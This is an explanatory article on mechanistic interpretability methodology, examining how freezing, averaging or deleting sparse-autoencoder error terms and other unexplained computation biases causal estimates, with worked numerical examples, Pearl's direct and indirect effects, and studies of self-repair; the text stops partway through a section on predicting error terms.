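# Treating the unexplained remainder as fixed when analyzing model computation

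## What is the unexplained remainder, and what does it mean to hold it fixed?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations turn its input into an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in which researchers break a network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. Researchers never manage to break current language models down completely. The unexplained remainder is the computation that falls outside the parts they can name.

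Holding the remainder fixed means keeping it at the value it had before an experiment while changing something else in the model, even where the model would have recomputed it. Whether this is harmless depends on what the remainder contains and what the analyst wants to know. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. If holding the remainder fixed leads to a wrong causal claim, a monitor based on that claim could miss those signs.

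### Activations, features and dictionaries

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between token positions, using a set of weights called the attention pattern to determine how much each position draws from the others. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's original vector. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token.

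An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. The residual stream is one such vector and, despite its name, is unrelated to the unexplained remainder.

A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to a single concept. One widely studied explanation is that networks represent more properties than their activations have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reviews this explanation at length. In this account, each property has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap. Such a direction is called a feature, and its coefficient is how strongly it is present.

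A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary of features that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder computes a coefficient for every feature, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tests public SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M. These SAEs have 32,768 features and keep 16 of them at each token position.

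Transcoders look similar but approximate a step of computation instead of reconstructing an activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a model that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a sparse sum of features. A cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the MLP outputs of later layers.

### Activation = reconstruction + error term

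Neither kind of dictionary is exact. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, split an activation as follows:

x = x̂ + e, with x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, the v's are feature directions, the f's are their coefficients, and b is a constant vector. The error term e is the difference x − x̂.

For example, an activation with only two numbers might be x = (5, 3). If the SAE uses the feature v₁ = (1, 0) with coefficient 4 and the feature v₂ = (0, 1) with coefficient 2, and b is zero, then the reconstruction is x̂ = (4, 2) and the error term is e = (1, 1). In a real model, the activation and the error term each have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

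Marks and colleagues minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty keeps the number of active features small but leaves a gap between x̂ and x, so training does not remove e. Their error terms account for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, a share usually called the fraction of variance unexplained. For a transcoder, the same identity holds with the true MLP output in place of x and the predicted output in place of x̂.

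The identity holds for any dictionary, however bad. An SAE that set every coefficient to zero would give x̂ = (0, 0) and e = (5, 3), and the two would still add up exactly to the activation. The identity is therefore no evidence that the features have captured anything.

The remainder can include more than error terms. An analysis may take the attention patterns as given without explaining why the model attended where it did. If an analysis singles out a circuit, a subset of components thought to carry out a task, everything outside the circuit is also part of the remainder.

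### Why researchers intervene, and with what values

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A simple classifier could probably predict many future tokens from the model's activations, even though the task needs no planning. To support a causal claim, researchers change an internal quantity and measure the effect on a metric, which is a number computed from the output.

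Marks and colleagues use the prompt "The teacher", and as metric the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of an internal quantity a is

effect = m(prompt, with a set to a′) − m(prompt)

where m is the metric and a′ is the value that a takes on the prompt "The teachers". A large effect means that a matters to the choice of verb on this pair of prompts.

The analyst can choose the replacement value a′ in several ways. Suppose that three prompts A, B and C produce the activations (5, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 2), and that the analyst wants to ablate the activation on prompt A, which means removing the information it carries. Zero ablation replaces (5, 3) with (0, 0). Mean ablation replaces it with the average over the three prompts, (2, 3). Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another prompt drawn from the set, such as (1, 4). The analyst can also apply these methods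 to a single feature's coefficient or to an error term.

Zero is the simplest choice, but according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023) it typically puts a network in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. But the mean can be a value that no prompt produces, as in the example, where none of the three prompts produces (2, 3).

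Mean and resample ablation can also give very different results. Suppose the metric is the amount by which the first number exceeds 2, or zero if it doesn't. At the mean activation (2, 3) the metric is 0. Resampling over all three prompts gives 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1. The results differ because mean ablation measures the effect of a single average activation, while resampling measures the effect of each real activation and then averages. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), authors often don't state the replacement value, the set of inputs behind it, or the metric, although results depend on all three.

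Patching copies a quantity from a run on one chosen input into a run on another. Resample ablation is a form of patching in which the source input is chosen less deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". We can test whether an activation carries information about the landmark by copying it from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checking whether the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Everything the two prompts share, such as their language and their being about a location, stays constant.

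Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the original value was necessary, and patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that works only if two earlier components are both right. Corrupting either one breaks the behavior, but restoring only one doesn't repair it, so an analyst who ran only the restoring experiment would miss both.

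*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes replacing a component's value for everything that depends on it from replacing it only as an input to one later component. This narrower kind of patching is already a form of freezing, because all the other routes out of the component carry the old value.

### Four things to do with the remainder

After editing a feature, an analyst also has to choose values for the rest of the model. To illustrate the options, suppose the next block adds the second number of the residual stream to the first, so that x = (5, 3) becomes y = (8, 3). An SAE at this later layer captures three quarters of the first number and all of the second, so its reconstruction is (6, 3) and its error term is (2, 0).

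Now the analyst removes the feature v₁ from x by subtracting 4 × (1, 0), which leaves (1, 3). The model's next block turns this into (4, 3). The later SAE reconstructs that as (3, 3), with a new error term of (1, 0). If the analyst works with the SAE's features and does not simply run the model, the later activation depends on the treatment of the error term:

| Treatment of the later error term | Its value after the edit | Later activation |
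|---|---|---|
| Freeze it at this prompt's value | (2, 0) | (5, 3) |
| Replace it with its mean over prompts A, B and C | (1.25, 0) | (4.25, 3) |
| Delete it | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Let the model recompute it | (1, 0) | (4, 3) |

Only recomputing the remainder is certain to reproduce what the model does. The other treatments all insert a value that does not depend on the edit. The mean comes closer than freezing here only because of the particular numbers in this example.

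Recomputation measures the total effect of an edit, which is the change in the metric when everything downstream can also change. It requires no dictionary at the later layers, because the analyst makes the edit and runs the rest of the model. Li points out that this measurement is exact for any single edit.

Freezing measures a direct effect, the change in the metric when specified other quantities are held fixed, and this can be exactly what a researcher wants. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model heading for "accountant" should first write "an". They found features for the planned word in Qwen-3 models and set them to zero, or to five times their usual value. Zeroing reduced the probability of a correct "an" and boosting raised it. When they repeated the edits with the model's other features frozen, zeroing reduced the probability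 less, and boosting lowered it about as often as it raised it. They concluded that the planned word acts partly through later features that promote "a" or "an". They froze features rather than error terms, but the same logic applies. The frozen result was a sound measure of the direct effect and would have misled only a reader who took it for the total effect.

Setting the remainder to a mean or resampled value instead tests whether the explained part suffices when the remainder carries no information about this particular prompt. Marks and colleagues test circuits this way, setting everything outside the circuit to its average over the task's data. These averages still reflect the task, but not the specific input.

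Deleting the unexplained remainder, or error term, is the harshest way to treat it, because the model must then run on the features alone. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder matches an MLP block's output) from replacement (how well the altered model as a whole approximates the original). Good reconstruction does not guarantee good replacement. When Marks and colleagues deleted the error term at a single layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. Deleting it at the output of a single attention block raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.05.

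When the remainder is left out, errors accumulate across layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and added no error terms. Their largest version had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. Those prompts excluded cases where the original model was wrong or very confident, so the figure is not an average over ordinary text.

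### Why freezing is convenient

Ameisen and colleagues close this gap for one chosen prompt by recording the error term, which is the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction, and adding it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations. On that prompt, the resulting "local replacement model" matches every activation and output of the original. Other researchers have extended this method from text-only models to image generation (*DifFRACT*, 2026) and to models that take both images and text (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

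The match lets an analyst study the model's real output on the prompt rather than a distorted one. But it is very weak evidence that the local model works the same way as the original, because it follows from x = x̂ + e and would hold even if the dictionary had no active features. Ameisen and colleagues caution that the two models may use different mechanisms. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

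Freezing the attention patterns, denominators and error terms also makes the input to each feature, before its activation threshold, exactly the sum of separate contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. If two earlier features contribute 3 and 1 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total is 4.5, and we can calculate the share each one supplied. Attribution graphs draw these contributions as arrows. The input can't be divided this cleanly in the unfrozen model, because changing one feature can alter the attention pattern through which another feature acts.

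Holding the remainder fixed still has the advantage of speed. In a linear model, a single backward pass from a feature gives the contributions of all earlier features to it, whereas recomputation needs a fresh run for every edit. For modest numbers of edits, though, recomputation can be faster. Li timed a predictor that reuses derivatives against exact recomputation of the next layer's coefficients. For the 48 edits at one token position, recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 processor and the predictor took 10.3. The predictor was still slower on that machine at 768 edits, although on an Apple M4 it was faster from 192 edits. These timings cover one block of a very small model, so they don't show which method would be faster for a graph with millions of arrows. They do mean that an analyst who wants to check a few dozen edits has little reason not to run the model.

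### Error terms at the edited layer and error terms downstream

"We kept the error term" can describe two quite different procedures.

Sometimes the error term is at the layer the analyst edits. Setting the coefficient of v₁ from 4 to 0 changes the reconstruction from (4, 2) to (0, 2). Adding back the old error term (1, 1) gives (1, 3), which is the original activation minus 4 × v₁. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes an equivalent shortcut for transcoders, which is to decode the difference between the new and old coefficients and add the result to the MLP output. The formula doesn't include the error term, which stays unchanged in the activation.

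Holding e constant is part of the edit. If the analyst recomputed it as the original activation minus the new reconstruction, it would become (5, 1), the sum would return to (5, 3), and the edit would have done nothing. Marks and colleagues had the same problem with derivatives: when their software treated e as x − x̂, every feature appeared to have zero effect, so they made it treat e as a constant. Deleting e would not be a cleaner edit, because the result, (0, 2), mixes the effect of removing the feature with the effect of removing the error. Even with e held constant, the first number of the edited activation is 1, not 0, so some of what the analyst meant to remove may remain in the error term.

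In other experiments the error term lies downstream of the edit, like the (2, 0) in the table, which the model would have changed to (1, 0) if it had not been frozen. Li does this in Pythia-70M, on the task of matching a verb to its subject. After an edit at layer 3, Li writes the predicted feature coefficients into layer 4, keeps layer 4's error term from before the edit, and lets the model run on from there. In the unmodified model that error term also changes and cancels part of the change in the decoded features, so the patch leaves out this cancellation.

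Methods that treat the error term at the edited layer the same way can still treat error terms at later layers differently. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, error terms influence later features but receive no influence from earlier ones, so no edit changes them. Marks and colleagues hold the error term constant when they compute the effect of a feature at the same layer, but let the influence of earlier layers pass through it in full. The two methods can therefore give different predicted effects for an edit at an early layer.

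## When does holding the remainder fixed give the wrong causal effect?

Suppose an analyst edits a feature to measure how the edit changes the model's output. Freezing the remainder gives a wrong answer if the edit would have changed the remainder and that change would have affected the output. Replacing the remainder with an average, or with its value on another prompt, can give a wrong answer even if the edit would not have changed the remainder, because a feature's effect can depend on what the rest of the model computes. Both problems are familiar in medicine and the social sciences, and interpretability researchers borrowed the definitions from those fields.

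### Total, natural direct and controlled direct effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which can strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through aspirin.

Let Z₁ be the amount of aspirin a patient takes when on the drug, and Z₀ the amount they take without it. Y(1, Z₁) is the patient's recovery with the drug and Z₁ aspirin, and Y(0, Z₀) is their recovery without the drug and with Z₀ aspirin. For a model, the edit corresponds to the drug, a later error term to the aspirin, and the metric m to recovery. The later activation is x̂ + e before the edit and x̂′ + e′ after it.

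| Effect | Drug example | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, Z₁) − Y(0, Z₀) | m(x̂′ + e′) − m(x̂ + e) |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, Z₀) − Y(0, Z₀) | m(x̂′ + e) − m(x̂ + e) |
| Controlled direct effect at z | Y(1, z) − Y(0, z) | m(x̂′ + z) − m(x̂ + z) |

The total, natural direct and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The total effect of the drug is that the patient recovers. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient takes without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is zero if we fix aspirin at none, and recovery if we fix it at a normal dose.

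Freezing the error term at its value on this prompt gives the natural direct effect, because that is its value without the edit. Setting it to its mean in both runs gives the controlled direct effect at the mean, and deleting it in both runs gives the controlled direct effect at zero. "Direct" means that the effect doesn't pass through the error term, though it may still pass through later features.

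Isolating the effect of an edit requires using the same remainder in both runs. If an analyst sets the remainder e to its mean μ in the edited run but compares the result with the untouched model, the difference m(x̂′ + μ) − m(x̂ + e) mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of ablating the remainder.

Pearl notes that in a linear system, the direct effect is the same whatever value we choose for the intermediate variable. In a nonlinear system, such as a language model, the direct effect depends on the value chosen. In medicine, the natural direct effect is also difficult to measure because it requires knowing how the same patient would behave both with and without the drug. An analyst can run a language model on the same prompt as often as necessary, and so can measure all three effects.

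### The bias from freezing an error term

Subtracting the total effect from the frozen estimate gives the bias:

frozen − true = m(x̂′ + e) − m(x̂′ + e′) ≈ −∇m · Δe

Here Δe = e′ − e is the change in the error term that freezing prevents, and ∇m is the gradient of the metric, which gives the metric's sensitivity to each number in the activation. The term m(x̂ + e) appears in both effects, so it cancels. The last step is exact if the metric is linear in the activation and approximate otherwise.

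For example, suppose the metric is the first number in the activation. Before the edit, the reconstruction contributes 6 and the error term 2, so the metric is 8. The edit raises the reconstruction's contribution to 9, and the error term's falls to 1, so the metric rises to 10. If the analyst freezes the error term at 2, the metric rises to 11 instead. The frozen estimate of the effect is therefore 3 when the true effect is 2, an overstatement of 50%. The formula also gives a bias of 1, since the gradient is 1 and Δe is −1.

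Freezing the error term overstates an effect when the error term changes in the opposite direction from the reconstruction, as Li observed in Pythia-70M, and understates it when both change in the same direction. In the example from the previous section, the edit lowered the reconstruction by 3 and the error term by 1, so the activation fell by 4 and freezing understated the change by a quarter.

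Holding the error term fixed biases the estimated effect only if the edit changes the error term and that change affects the metric. The bias depends on the change, not on the error term's size, so even a small error term can cause a large bias if it changes in a direction to which the metric is sensitive. Biases of opposite sign can cancel in an average over prompts, so an accurate average doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any one prompt.

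The approximation can miss a bias entirely when the metric has a threshold. Suppose the metric m is the amount by which the activation exceeds 10.5, or zero if it doesn't. The true activation after the edit is 10, so the true effect is zero. The frozen activation is 11, which gives an effect of 0.5. The gradient at the true activation is zero, so the approximation predicts no bias instead of 0.5. For such metrics, computing the two values of m is safer than relying on the gradient.

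The exact version of the formula is a case of a general identity. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, that indirect effect comes from returning only the error term from e′ to e while leaving the edited features in place. So the bias from freezing the remainder is the causal effect of undoing the remainder's response to the edit.

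### Interaction: AND gates and OR gates

Even if the remainder doesn't respond to an edit, its value can determine whether the edit changes the output. Suppose a feature f and the remainder r are each 0 or 1, and the analyst switches f from 1 to 0. The output is either "f AND r", which equals f × r, or "f OR r", which equals f + r − f × r.

| Value of the remainder | Change in "f AND r" | Change in "f OR r" |
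|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 (its mean, if half of prompts have each value) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When r is 1, the feature determines the AND gate's output and has no effect on the OR gate's, and the reverse is true when r is 0. Setting r to its mean makes the feature appear half as important as it is on some prompts, and makes it appear to matter on others where it doesn't. If r is 1 on a given prompt and would stay at 1 when the feature changes, freezing r gives exactly the right total effect and mean ablation gives the wrong one. However, that result does not show the feature's effect on prompts where r is 0.

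Freezing the remainder fails badly when the remainder both interacts with the feature and responds to it. Pearl's patient is an example with an AND gate. If switching on the feature also switches on the remainder, the output goes from 0 to 1. With the remainder frozen at 0, the output stays at 0 and the analyst concludes that the feature has no effect. In the corresponding OR gate, the remainder acts as a backup for the feature. A post by Niels and Iván about metrics for evaluating circuits describes a toy network in which either of two nodes can do part of a task, and the first normally inhibits the second. Ablating the first node doesn't hurt the full network's performance, because the second takes over. In a circuit that leaves out the second node, the same ablation halves performance.

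Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied interaction in activation patching, where everything outside the patched component plays the role of the remainder. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run (noising) measures the component's effect while the routes around it carry clean values. Patching a clean value into a corrupted run (denoising) measures it while they carry corrupted ones. The two estimates differ by the interaction:

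interaction = m(both clean) − m(only the component clean) − m(only the rest clean) + m(both corrupted)

If clean values are 1 and corrupted values are 0, the interaction is 1 for an AND gate, −1 for an OR gate, and 0 for addition. For smooth metrics, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that it equals δ_M · H · δ_B, where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in what the rest of the model sends around the component, and H is the average curvature of the metric between the clean and corrupted states. The interaction is therefore zero if either part doesn't change or if their effects add up.

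They then scored every attention head in both directions on five tasks and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts, and on those tasks it fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. At correlations that low, two researchers who patch in opposite directions would name largely different heads as important. Very similar prompts reduce this disagreement because they keep both δ_M and δ_B small.

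Some benchmarks for circuit-finding methods wouldn't reveal this problem. They use small transformers that researchers compile from known programs, so that the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models.

### What noising and denoising can find

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out which gates' inputs each direction of patching can detect. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and denoising finds neither, as with the component in the previous section that needs two earlier components to both be right. For an OR gate, denoising finds both inputs and noising finds neither, because either input alone keeps the output on. Both directions find the inputs of what they call an ADDER gate, whose output is a sum.

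Searching for a circuit by removing one connection at a time adds a further distortion. Removing the first input of an OR gate changes nothing, so the search discards it. The second input then looks essential because it is the only one left. The order of the search determines which input ends up in the circuit.

To test this in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues ran existing circuit-finding methods with both noising and denoising. They classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR connection changed it little, and for ADDER gates, removing two connections changed it significantly more than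 removing one.

These results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Chen and colleagues picked out the OR connections because noising had not found them, so unsurprisingly, removing one had little effect. The classification also requires the two searches to return circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will be misclassified as AND.

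In another test, which doesn't depend on these labels, they repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For one method, with circuits of 1,000 connections on a name-completion task, pairs found by noising disagreed on about 90 more connections than pairs found by combining both directions. We'd expect this if noising picks arbitrarily among redundant inputs. Since most circuit-finding methods use noising, published circuits probably leave out a good deal of redundancy.

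### Self-repair

Redundant components also change what they do when another component fails. After an ablation, later parts of the model often adjust their output in ways that make up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the actual change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect on that score. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. ΔDE is also what an analyst would predict with everything downstream frozen. Self-repair is therefore the bias from freezing with its sign reversed.

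Freezing a later component can give the wrong causal effect even when that component isn't a backup that activates only after a failure. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a token's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x. Freezing the later component gives a predicted fall of x, more than three times the actual fall.

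McGrath and colleagues documented the effect in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect by converting its output straight into token scores, and its total effect by ablating the layer, replacing its output with the output from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also break things downstream. After ablations around the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less.

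Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families. The repair was noisy, and for the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the original contribution on another. Part of the self-repair came from the denominator the model uses to rescale its final activation. Ablating a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. They estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Attribution graphs freeze these denominators, so they leave out this part of self-repair.

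In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when we freeze the components that respond to an ablation. They used the usual test case, indirect object identification. A typical prompt says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", and the metric is the score of "Mary" minus that of "John". When they removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that mainly copy the correct name, the metric fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the metric by a further 0.57, which raised the estimated effect of removing the three heads to about 0.85, three times the true effect of 0.28.

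Backups are also hard to find by testing components one at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any measure of individual components in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate with and without the main heads present, and look for candidates whose effect is larger when the main heads are absent. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

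Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on six Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ablated name-copying heads until the direct loss was roughly 0.8, and recorded how much the metric actually fell. They also froze the heads that respond most to the ablation and let everything else run.

| Model size | Loss predicted with everything else frozen | Actual loss | Loss with only the responding heads frozen |
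|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

The frozen estimate has the wrong sign in the three smallest models, where removing the heads slightly improved performance. In the larger models, it has the right sign but is still much too high. Freezing only part of the response can give a less accurate estimate than freezing all of it. At 2.8B, partial freezing gives a loss of 1.77, twice the fully frozen estimate and nearly four times the actual loss, because the components that could still change increased the loss on balance.

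No fixed correction would make these estimates accurate, because the share of the direct loss that a model recovers varies. The 6.9B model recovered about a third, compared with about 70% in the similarly sized model that McGrath and colleagues studied on a different task. At 12B, freezing the responding heads still raised the loss from 0.58 to 1.02, so the table is not evidence that self-repair disappears in large models.

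Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their explanation, which resembles the 0.7x example, the opposing component is active all along, and an ablation removes the signal it was opposing. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on the original statement to their value on a statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the size of the step. Of those 68, 52 opposed the original change and 16 reinforced it.

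If that is right, freezing the remainder is no safer for small edits than for large ones. When the response is proportional to the edit, halving the edit halves both the true effect and the bias, so the frozen estimate is wrong by the same percentage. But the evidence covers a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping in an opposite value may not shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

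### When the direct effect is what the analyst wants

Pearl gives several cases where the direct effect is more useful. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which also cause thrombosis. The total effect therefore depends on how likely the women in a study were to become pregnant, while the direct effect reflects a biological relationship that should carry over to other populations. In discrimination cases, a court asks whether an employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of a different sex but had the same qualifications.

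In interpretability, the closest equivalent is asking what a component writes to the output. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines attention heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Its main analysis measures the direct effect by replacing the head's output with an average after every other component has run. This is reasonable for describing the head's own role, because the weights that turn its output into token scores are the same on every prompt, while self-repair varies from token to token. An appendix checks that the conclusions also hold for total effects.

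The case for direct effects is stronger if self-repair is partly an artifact of ablation. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablations can produce internal states that no input would produce and that models never learned to handle. If later components respond only because these states are unnatural, the frozen estimate may better describe how the intact model arrived at its answer, though it would still poorly predict what happens if someone removes the component.

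In Pearl's examples, we know what we are holding fixed, such as pregnancy or an applicant's qualifications. Hanna and Ameisen also knew this when they froze named features to find out how a planned word affects the choice between "a" and "an". An error term, however, mixes together whatever the dictionary failed to capture, so we don't know what we are holding fixed. Freezing it gives the effect that doesn't pass through that mixture. That effect is well defined, but researchers rarely set out to measure it.

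Freezing is also the right way to measure how much the frozen part contributes. Gong and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues, ran the damaged model with and without the responding heads frozen, and took the difference as the heads' share of the repair. An analyst can do the same for error terms by running the edited model normally, then again with the later error term set to its value from before the edit. The difference between the two results is the bias that freezing the error term introduces for that prompt.

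## Is the remainder noise, or does it carry part of the computation?

If an SAE's error terms contained nothing the model uses, freezing them would do little harm. The bias described in the previous section arises when an edit changes an error term and that change affects the output. Random noise may change too, but it has no systematic effect on the output. If an error term carries steps of the computation, an edit is likely to change it, and that change is likely to affect the output.

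Researchers have tested error terms in several ways, and a positive result means something different for each test.

| Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| Delete the error term, or set it to its average, and look for damage | The model works badly without it |
| Predict the error term from the activation, or read a property off it | It has structure or contains information, which the model may or may not use |
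| Swap in the error term from another prompt, and check whether the answer moves towards that prompt's answer | It carries information that the model uses on these prompts |

Deleting the error term gives the weakest evidence. The remaining reconstruction may be "off distribution", meaning unlike any vector the model produces on real text, and the model may then fail even if the error term held no information about the task. Swapping in another prompt's error term also creates an unusual combination, but that alone would not explain a shift toward the other prompt's answer. If the error term from "The teachers" makes the model favor "are" after "The teacher", it must contain information about grammatical number.

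### Random errors of the same size

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) asked whether SAE errors behave like random ones. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, over 2 million tokens. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the reconstruction was. He measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

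In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. SAE reconstructions tend to be slightly shorter than the original activations, but this didn't cause the larger effect, since shortening the originals by the same amount changed almost nothing. A build-up of errors across the text didn't cause it either, because the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. The results varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions doing no more harm than a typical random error and some doing far more.

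Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, but he also had doubts about the comparison with random errors. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500 of them, and the model mostly ignores the rest. A random error then puts only half of its squared length into dimensions that matter. KL divergence grows roughly with the squared length of a small error, so an error of the same length that lay entirely within the 500 would raise it about twice as much. SAE errors would therefore seem about twice as damaging as random ones even if they were random within those 500 dimensions.

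One commenter on the post thought the gap might count in favor of SAEs. Later layers read an activation along particular directions and may filter out small disturbances. A random error is spread over all directions, while the error from a slightly wrong coefficient lies entirely along a direction that the model reads. An SAE that had found all the right features but estimated their coefficients imperfectly could therefore look worse than random noise.

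Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two activations other than the one under test and scaled it to the size of the SAE error. Some of these activations came from real text, and others were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They reproduced Gurnee's gap with his original baseline, but the realistic errors generally did about as much damage as the SAE reconstructions. The two were nearly equal at layer 6 but matched less consistently at other layers.

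This reply removes most of the reason to call SAE errors pathological, but it doesn't make them harmless. If activations are sums of features, as Lee and Heimersheim assume when they justify their baseline, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features. In that case, leaving out the error term does about as much damage as adding an arbitrary feature mixture of the same length. Both experiments measure damage but don't show what the error terms contain.

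The baseline matters because GPT-2 is not equally sensitive in all directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani et al., 2024) found further evidence that the model reacts more strongly to a push towards a real activation than to a push in a random direction. It also found that real activations sit on a plateau, a region where small disturbances barely change the output, while artificial activations built from SAE features with realistic statistics do not. So even these realistic combinations of features miss something about real activations.

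### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined how much of an error term they could predict with a linear function of the activation (a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant).

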